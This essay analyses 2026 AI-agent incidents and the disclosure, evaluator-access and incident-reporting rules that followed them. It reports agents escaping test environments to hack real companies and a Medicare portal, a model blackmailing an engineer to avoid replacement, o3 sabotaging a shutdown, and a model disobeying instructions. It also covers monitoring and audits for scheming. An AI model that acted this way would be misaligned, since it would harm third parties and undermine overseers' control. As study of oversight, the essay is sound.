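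Google's incidents happened in May, during tests run by Irregular, an outside firm that also ran the tests in Anthropic's case. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google gave two reasons for not announcing them: the model had stopped once it identified the systems as real, and the three companies had suffered no harm. Google had notified the companies but didn't name them or the model involved.

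Google's argument has some merit, since companies can't announce every harmless error. But one of Anthropic's three models had also stopped by itself, and Anthropic published that case along with the other two. The two companies had similar facts and reached opposite conclusions about what they should tell the public, so the industry had no settled norm for disclosure in the summer of 2026.

The most extensive records concern an incident in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November at a senator's request. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed the public tip-off address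 of Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff found the email the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York about the breach on 23 September (24 September in Australia) and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had needed the time for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to 18 July, but the released documents put it in June.

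| Case | Conduct | Company knew | Victim knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mid-July | Days after the victim | Within days | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's part |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Late July at the latest | Date not published | 18 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10–11 September | 24 September in Australia |

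The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the day of the agent's access to the day OpenAI emailed the agency. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It then took at least 29 days to send the email. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the second period. OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely to shorten the first.

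The government also caused delays. Nine days passed between the email and the first message to the prime minister's office. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Victims may want to keep an incident quiet, for example because they are embarrassed about weak security or want to fix it before anyone else tries to exploit it.

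### What the cases have in common

The delay in the next table runs from the start of the conduct to the first public account of it.

| Case | Who could observe it | Strength of the evidence | Identifiable victims | Could the public name who was responsible? | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Every user | Strong, because users could share the replies | No particular ones | At once | Days | OpenAI restored the old version and promised new launch checks |
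| Grok's images | Anyone on X | Strong, because the images were public | Yes, the people in the photographs | At once | None | X restricted image editing, and regulators opened investigations |
| Zurich experiment | Anyone could read the comments, but few could tell what they were | Strong once the moderators listed the accounts | Yes, by username | The university, but not the researchers | Five months | The researchers didn't publish, and the university promised stricter review |
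| Meta's private variants | Meta and the site's operators | Moderate, because outsiders had to infer the number | No | Yes, once specialists looked | Weeks or months | The website changed its policy |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face and OpenAI, each in part | Strong, with records on both sides | Yes, it named itself | Only after OpenAI came forward | Days | METR and Redwood investigated, and Anthropic checked its records |
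| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic and its tester | Detailed, but from Anthropic's own account | Not publicly | Only after Anthropic came forward | About three months | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests, planned closer monitoring and sought a review by METR |
| Gemini's entries | Google and its tester | Weaker, from short statements to the press | Not publicly | Only after a press report | About four months | Google and Irregular changed the testing process |
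| Medicare portal | OpenAI, and a government that missed it | Strong, from OpenAI's notice and the agency's logs | Yes, a government agency | Only after OpenAI's email | 14 weeks | OpenAI apologised, and Australia ordered a review and planned new rules |

Conduct became public sooner when more people could see it. The Hugging Face breach is the only hidden case that became public within days, because the victim had good monitoring and chose to publish. In the other three, the company responsible held the main record, and the public didn't find out for months.

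Severity doesn't explain well how strongly governments respond. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the Medicare information "not particularly sensitive" and that Albanese described the breach as minor. Anthropic's worst incident was arguably more serious, since it reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. But Anthropic's victims haven't been publicly named, so reporters can't ask them how the company treated them. The victim in Australia was a government, which could hold a press conference and change the law.

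The company's control of the evidence also affects what people argue about. Nobody could deny that ChatGPT had flattered its users, so OpenAI and its critics discussed what had gone wrong and how to fix it. When only the company has the records, it can choose what to call the event. Google said its incidents weren't misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Anthropic described its own as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Either description may be right, but outsiders need the logs to check it. KBIA reports that even the Australian government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing.

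Other differences between the cases could explain part of the pattern. OpenAI could easily restore an older version of GPT-4o, so it might have acted quickly even with fewer complaints. The Medicare breach came to light after two months of news about similar incidents had alarmed governments. Eight cases are too few to separate these influences.

### The cases nobody has disclosed

Any such table leaves out the cases that nobody has disclosed. A table drawn up on 1 July 2026 would have contained none of the four hidden cases, although Anthropic's first breach, Google's three entries and the Medicare access had already happened. All four became public between 16 July and 24 September. This timing may reflect when people started looking more than when models started to misbehave. People couldn't react to these cases while they were hidden, as with underground nuclear tests and the engineers'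 private objections.

Because of the missing cases, the true average delay for hidden conduct is probably longer than the table suggests. A delay can be measured only once the incident becomes public, so today's average leaves out an incident from May that comes out next year or never. No one can estimate what share of hidden incidents become public, because that would require knowing how many there are.

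### How one disclosure leads to another

Anthropic's records had contained the evidence since April, but nobody at the company had a reason to search them until OpenAI published its account. Anthropic acknowledges this and commends OpenAI for publishing. It also calls its review "proactive", which is fair in that no victim had complained. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI agents, remarks that "logs no one queries are archaeology" and objects that the party that caused the harm held the evidence but looked at it only after an outside event.

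The incidents occurred in only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so finding them required a large search. An outside auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. An occasional spot check would almost certainly have missed them, so a company can honestly report that it looked and found no incidents even when some occurred.

On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, the firm the companies had in common, about its findings, and Irregular told all the affected AI companies in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular may have had other sources, but the dates suggest that Anthropic's search helped its competitors find out about their own incidents. Meta, another client, also disclosed a case. OpenAI meanwhile found the Medicare access by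 searching billions of its own test and training runs for unintended behaviour.

A victim's blog post in July therefore probably did much to reveal a breach that had happened in Australia a month earlier. Anthropic confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own review, and Fortune (2026) reported the same at the time. The evidence that the Hugging Face breach prompted OpenAI's search is weaker, because it is based only on the dates, and OpenAI might have begun the search anyway.

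Disclosing second is also easier. When Anthropic published, Fortune pointed out that it was the second major AI company to make such an admission that month, so readers already knew that such incidents happened. That fits the threshold model, but the two disclosures did not prompt Google to follow. Google had known about its own incidents since late July at the latest and still said nothing for about seven weeks.

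The July review covered only tests in which a model could have reached the internet, so its figures were a minimum. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after a researcher had resigned over safety. That incident may have fallen outside the review's scope or happened afterwards.

### The penalty for disclosing

Companies that publish unflattering facts can suffer for it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, set at a fictional company, the model read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It frequently threatened to expose the affair. In another test, it reported supposed wrongdoing to the authorities. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the alarmed headlines and the backlash on social media, where some people argued that the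 results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman thought other companies would probably disclose less to avoid the same treatment.

Her worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Google and OpenAI delayed or omitted system cards in March and April, before the backlash, so it can't have caused those decisions. Anthropic itself kept publishing. Outsiders have almost no way to tell whether the backlash led any other company to withhold something, because a company that stays silent has no reason to explain why.

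In September 2026, ETV Bharat wrote that Claude, unlike Gemini, hadn't stopped when it realised it was in real companies' systems. This was true of one of Anthropic's models, but another had stopped. Readers could hold the failure against Anthropic because it had published a long account of how each model behaved. Google, which had given a newspaper a few sentences, looked better in the comparison.

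Some invented numbers show how the penalty could affect a company's decision. Suppose that admitting an incident costs the company 10 points of reputation, and that having someone else expose it costs 30. Let p be the chance of exposure. Staying silent then costs 30 × p on average, so a company that cares only about its reputation will disclose when

10 < 30 × p,

that is, when p is above one in three. If critics punish honest companies so harshly that disclosure costs 20 points, p has to be above two in three. If they save their anger for companies that hide things, so that exposure costs 60 and disclosure still costs 10, one in six is enough.

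| Cost of disclosing | Cost of being exposed | Company discloses if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 20 | 30 | 67% |
| 10 | 60 | 17% |

Visibility matters here because it raises the chance that an incident will become known even if the company says nothing. Once Hugging Face had gone public and was looking for its attacker, OpenAI could expect that someone might trace the agents. Anthropic raised that chance itself when it told three organisations and a testing firm what had happened. Companies also have other motives for disclosure. An Anthropic product manager told Goldman that the company hoped its openness would put pressure on rivals to be safer. Anthropic's July post also urged other companies to search their own records, which they could do only if they knew there was something to look for.

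The reaction to a disclosure also depends on who is reading. Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophancy episode "relatively thin". Willison (2025) said he was delighted with the longer one published a few days later and compared it to a good engineering report on a system failure. Goldman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that people who track the technology closely, as he does, are the ones who need such information. A company that writes for specialists may gain their respect and still get frightening headlines.

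Albanese's criticism was mostly the kind that encourages openness. He objected to the breach, but also to the delay and the use of a public inbox. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Another company could learn to report sooner and to telephone someone. It could also conclude that OpenAI would have faced less scrutiny in September if it had sent no email, since the Australian government hadn't noticed the breach.

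OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring companies to report such breaches, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Both had already faced the consequences of disclosing, and a reporting duty would expose their competitors to the same consequences. Australia has since accepted a recommendation along these lines. But its government was also selective about what it disclosed, releasing the review's 18 recommendations and withholding the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

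### Models that outsiders may never use

Outsiders can check some claims about a released model. In the same month as the Opus 4 card, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, announced that in its tests OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Outsiders cannot run such a test on a model that a company keeps internal.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that can do AI research, and 20 of the researchers gave a clear answer. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on things like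 the company's culture or government intervention.

Interviewees gave mostly commercial reasons for secrecy. In 12 of the interviews, people said a company wouldn't want to speed up its competitors' research. In ten, they said computing power is scarce and may be worth more to the company's own researchers than to its customers. In six, they mentioned security, including the risk that rivals would copy a model by studying its answers. In ten interviews, people cited the need for revenue as a reason against secrecy. A startup founder argued that companies have to raise billions every year and must show investors that sales are growing, so holding back a model is expensive.

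The sample is small and not very representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed. They found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or recommendations from earlier participants, so the group had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers. They also used an AI model to sort the answers into categories. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research models for themselves. This claim is looser than the one about keeping them internal, which may explain the higher number.

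The participants were predicting what companies would do, and only some worked at one. Events since then don't fully match either prediction. The study defined a research-capable model broadly, as one that can contribute meaningfully to developing the most advanced AI. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. Anthropic also sells Claude models to the public, so at least some models that help with AI research have been released.

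Companies disclose some facts about their internal models sooner than others. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had done impressive mathematics. In July it disclosed that the same model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and had posted them on GitHub. Transformer calculates that this disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. The post had been public, but outsiders had no reason to think that a model had posted it against instructions.

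One participant in the interviews expected companies to train a powerful model, keep it for their own use, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Customers could test the product and read its system card, but they still would not know how much less capable it was than the model the company used itself.

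## How criticism becomes a pledge, a procedure or a law

Customers can't test a model that a company keeps for its own use, so critics have asked AI companies to let outside experts work inside the company, with access to its tests and records, and to report incidents in which a model does something it shouldn't. By December 2026, both requests had led to promises and some new procedures, but existing laws covered only part of what critics wanted.

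### Three stages of a norm

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described the spread of new norms among governments as a process with three stages.

The first is emergence, when a few people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong or that a new one is needed. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, who saw wounded soldiers left to die after a battle in 1859. He campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral, and helped found the Red Cross, which gave him an organisation to speak through.

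In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm largely because others have and because they want other governments to think well of them. In the third stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted, as most now do with women's right to vote. Laws, professional training and office routines keep it going.

A tipping point separates the first and second stages, and many norms never reach it. Finnemore and Sikkink say it rarely comes before about a third of governments have adopted the norm. About 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. It also matters whether the adopters include critical states, whose refusal would defeat the purpose of the norm, such as major producers of mines.

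The theory is about states, and a third of the leading AI developers is only two or three companies, so the fraction isn't much use here. The idea of a critical state applies better, because a norm about the most advanced models has little effect if OpenAI or Anthropic ignores it.

### From outside tests to a pledge

Companies had used outside testers for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The GPT-5 tests covered deception, cyberattacks and whether the model could plan laboratory work in biology. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations in partnership with developers going back to March 2023.

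Such tests mostly show what a nearly finished model can do and reveal less about how training made it that way. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models are scheming against their developers, wanted outsiders to inspect training runs. It argued that detecting scheming takes special skills that have little to do with making a product, so having one outside group do the work for several developers would be efficient. That requires the practice to be normal "rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative developer". Apollo admitted that inspectors would need to see some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world.

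Apollo and METR fit the description of norm entrepreneurs quite well, though they were also proposing more work for organisations like themselves. By June 2026 Google wanted something similar. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the company's new policy framework called for government-overseen audits of the most advanced models.

The public pledges came on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed three steps (set out in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). The first was for every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company does what it claims, report incidents, and examine training as well as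 finished models. The second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination among governments, including authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Sam Altman replied that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. If they did, customers would not see the most capable models, and there would be more need for evaluators inside the companies.

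Amodei has described another way for practices to spread between companies. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. That would be preference falsification in favour of a good practice, and rivals might drop the practice once they no longer believed recruits cared so much.

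### The evaluators' conditions and the accord

"Employee-like access" could mean many things. Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which gave the phrase a more exact meaning. The letter had five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, with full control over what they write. They have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
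- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can remove only information that would harm a few interests such as security or privacy, and only for a limited time.
- The company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they have funding that would survive such conclusions.
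- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who assess risk, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several people who work for evaluators and so had an obvious interest in good terms. Still, outsiders could check any later agreement against the letter's list, just as they could score companies against the White House commitments of 2023.

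On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A single company's pledge became a joint commitment in 17 days, which looks like a cascade. But signing an accord is much easier than letting an auditor read the company's files. Anthropic took 33 days from its pledge to announce terms with an evaluator, and OpenAI took 65.

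### Two sets of terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each would do:

- Apollo would assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice.
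- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and would test its monitoring.
- Transluce would look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models during training.

The table compares the METR agreement at Anthropic with the Apollo agreement at OpenAI, the most detailed of the four.

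| | Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who assess risk | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Six people for four months, with material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold some for technical, security or commercial reasons |
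| Staff | Frank one-to-one conversations | Employees may share what they would share with a colleague, with the same exceptions | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Apollo may suggest others |
| Funding | No payment that depends on findings | METR says it takes no pay for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models | Infobae describes Apollo as hired by OpenAI |
| Publication | Evaluators keep editorial control | No veto. Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |
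| Scope | Systems, incidents and company practices | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' aims |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) give most of the terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives many of OpenAI's terms with Apollo. METR's statement about pay covers its risk assessments in general, not the Anthropic agreement specifically.

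Anthropic's terms are closer to the Forum's conditions but don't meet all of them. The Forum allows companies to withhold the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture, or internal design, because it says such details are too likely to leak. This gap matters because a model's design affects whether people can read its reasoning. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had raised concerns internally about new designs that could make systems harder to understand, according to Hindustan Times.

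OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of evaluators. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio does and can publish without approval.

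Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, may not be fully independent. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

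Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits in terms of access, but bank examiners have legal authority and aren't chosen by the banks. Experts told Reuters that the independence of AI evaluators is a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI decide who does the reviews.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

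Mowshowitz is pleased with OpenAI's agreements because the partners are credible, the questions are worth asking and, in his view, nobody forced OpenAI to do it. But he says they don't meet Altman's pledge of 12 September to give employee-level access. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it said they supported its commitments under the White House accord, which he thinks is plausible, but it didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from that pledge, and hopes he is wrong.

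Omissions from a company's blog post are fairly weak evidence of its intentions, and the terms of the assessors' access are better evidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce, one of the four, has said that its assessment isn't comparable to employee-level access.

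OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier and pointed to an existing set of terms, AEF-1, that some evaluators had begun to use. But the Forum also said that far more work was needed, and no official body has adopted either document. So OpenAI is right that no binding standards exist, although it could have explained why it fell short of these proposals.

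The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and had interpreted the assessment's entire scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence ongoing talks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

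Apollo agreed to check four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring subversion out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. The dispute matters because records from part of one model's training bear mainly on the first claim and can't show what other models did when OpenAI's own staff used them. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

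Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Apollo's reports may help, because its terms let it list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms as moving through emergence, cascade and internalization. The norm of letting outsiders assess AI companies from within has emerged and reached something like a cascade, though so far more companies have promised this access than have given it. The norm is still far from internalized. If it were, people would be as surprised by a company that refused to let evaluators read its records as they would be now by a listed company without an auditor.

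### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting, by contrast, began without a pledge. Companies disclosed specific breaches in the summer of 2026, after Hugging Face had disclosed its own, and only later wrote down how they would report incidents.

OpenAI introduced a reporting framework on 16 September. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson later described the framework as a way to identify when AI agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Other developers have been less systematic, at least in public. Anthropic searched its test records and published what it found, while Google confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper reported them.

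The incidents vary so much that it is hard to say what a company should report. OpenAI disclosed one that occurred in a test run by Irregular, an outside firm whose tests had also gone wrong with Anthropic's and Google's models. Irregular told OpenAI's models to break into a fictional target and said they had no internet access. But the firm had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model mistook the real website for the target and attacked it. The model didn't disobey instructions or break out of the test environment, so a rule that covered only disobedient models would miss this case, even though the distinction would matter little to the website's owner.

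A company that sets its own definition can also choose how much to reveal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, his complaint says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80.

No court has tested these allegations, and the difference may be less serious than it looks. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state. It doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and the company may have thought some of the cases too minor to publish. But someone outside the company has to see the full list to confirm that. The investigators got the list because a state, unlike a journalist, can demand information.

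A company can have a sound reporting framework and still respond slowly to an incident. The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, four days after OpenAI introduced its framework, in which an agent reportedly escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint, training continued for another two hours before people stepped in.

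Embedded evaluators could make incident reports easier to trust, which is perhaps the strongest practical connection between the two norms. Anthropic's agreement lets METR publish its own account of incidents, so Anthropic no longer solely controls which ones the public hears about. The gain in trust also depends on METR having time to search for incidents that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

### What the law requires

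Companies still decide whether to disclose most incidents publicly, but some laws require them to tell the government about the worst ones. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, now closely resembles it. The European Union's AI Act is broader, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply.

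| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, and fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish one | The code asks for one, which goes to the EU's AI Office |
| Incidents | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours | To the AI Office without undue delay. The code sets limits of 2 to 15 days for a first report |
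| Outside audit | Not required by SB 53, though developers must say how they use outside assessors | Not required | Not required by the Act. The code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York date. The duty to evaluate models comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Apollo Research notes that the code requires these evaluations to cover loss of control, among other large-scale risks. Developers don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused to in 2025, but those that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act. The table leaves out the Illinois transparency bill and the Californian auditing bill that OpenAI backed.

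SB 53 covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident", which leaves out some of what people would call an incident. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, and the second is death or injury after the developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke this behavior.

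The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack fits the fourth description, but an agent quietly reading another organisation's files probably doesn't. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about such a case, which is longer than any of the deadlines in the table. SB 53 may not have required the company to report it at all. Reports under SB 53 go to California's emergency office, which doesn't have to pass them on to the victim or the public. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

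The European rules come closer, because the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act is about models that companies put on the European market, and the main model in the July attack was internal.

This may be part of the reason why Bonta's case doesn't rest mainly on the new statute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims, both under older laws that apply to any business. One is that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. The state wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against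 both named defendants, that would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people it thinks OpenAI misled, and the total might then be far larger. The court order would probably matter more in either case.

### A norm that has only begun

A company that lets in an outside evaluator gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it can do so alone without falling far behind its rivals. A limit on what companies may build is harder to adopt, because the first company to accept one may lose to its rivals. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits for AI developers. That norm is still emerging. It has a prominent advocate but needs other companies to agree.

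It resembles the second step in Amodei's plan, under which companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments. Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In September, such help seemed unlikely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

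### Whether scrutiny caused the changes

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed AI laws in 2025. The breaches and resignations of 2026 came too late to have caused any of these laws, just as Beecher's paper can't have caused a rule adopted four months before it. Earlier criticism may have contributed, since the text of California's law, SB 53, describes companies' voluntary reporting as uneven.

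The pledges and agreements of autumn 2026 did follow the scandals, but several other things were happening at the same time.

Companies say they were reacting to what their technology could do. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face showed agents going well beyond their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman said pacing had already been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks.

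This explanation has some merit, but it doesn't rule out the influence of scrutiny. A company sees its own models improving long before anyone else does, and Anthropic had been building its system of tiers since the previous year. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. But the public learned of the attack because the victim disclosed it, and outside evaluators then explained how the agents had behaved. Amodei's essay also appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Scrutiny may therefore have brought forward an existing plan and made it more ambitious.

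Fear of lawsuits explains OpenAI's conduct less well than the dates suggest. Its agreements with the four assessors became public the day California sued, but contracts like these take weeks to negotiate, so the filing can't have prompted them. OpenAI did have some warning, though. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a subpoena followed in October.

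Yet the threat of a lawsuit can also make a company more secretive, because a frank report may become evidence. California's complaint cites the number of incidents that OpenAI itself gave investigators. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. Liability might better explain why OpenAI wanted a say over what Apollo publishes than why it let Apollo in.

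Anthropic also had investors to consider. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had confidentially submitted a draft of the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. Alberto mentions readers who took Amodei's essay for marketing ahead of the listing, though he accepts the worries as sincere. Karpf (2026) argues more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives do make the risks worse, as Amodei says, but that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He also doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

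A company in the lead may well gain if everyone slows down together, which could explain the call for pacing. Self-interest explains less well why Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, since a damning report just before a share sale would be expensive. A company that only wanted good publicity could have asked for more control and probably still received most of the praise.

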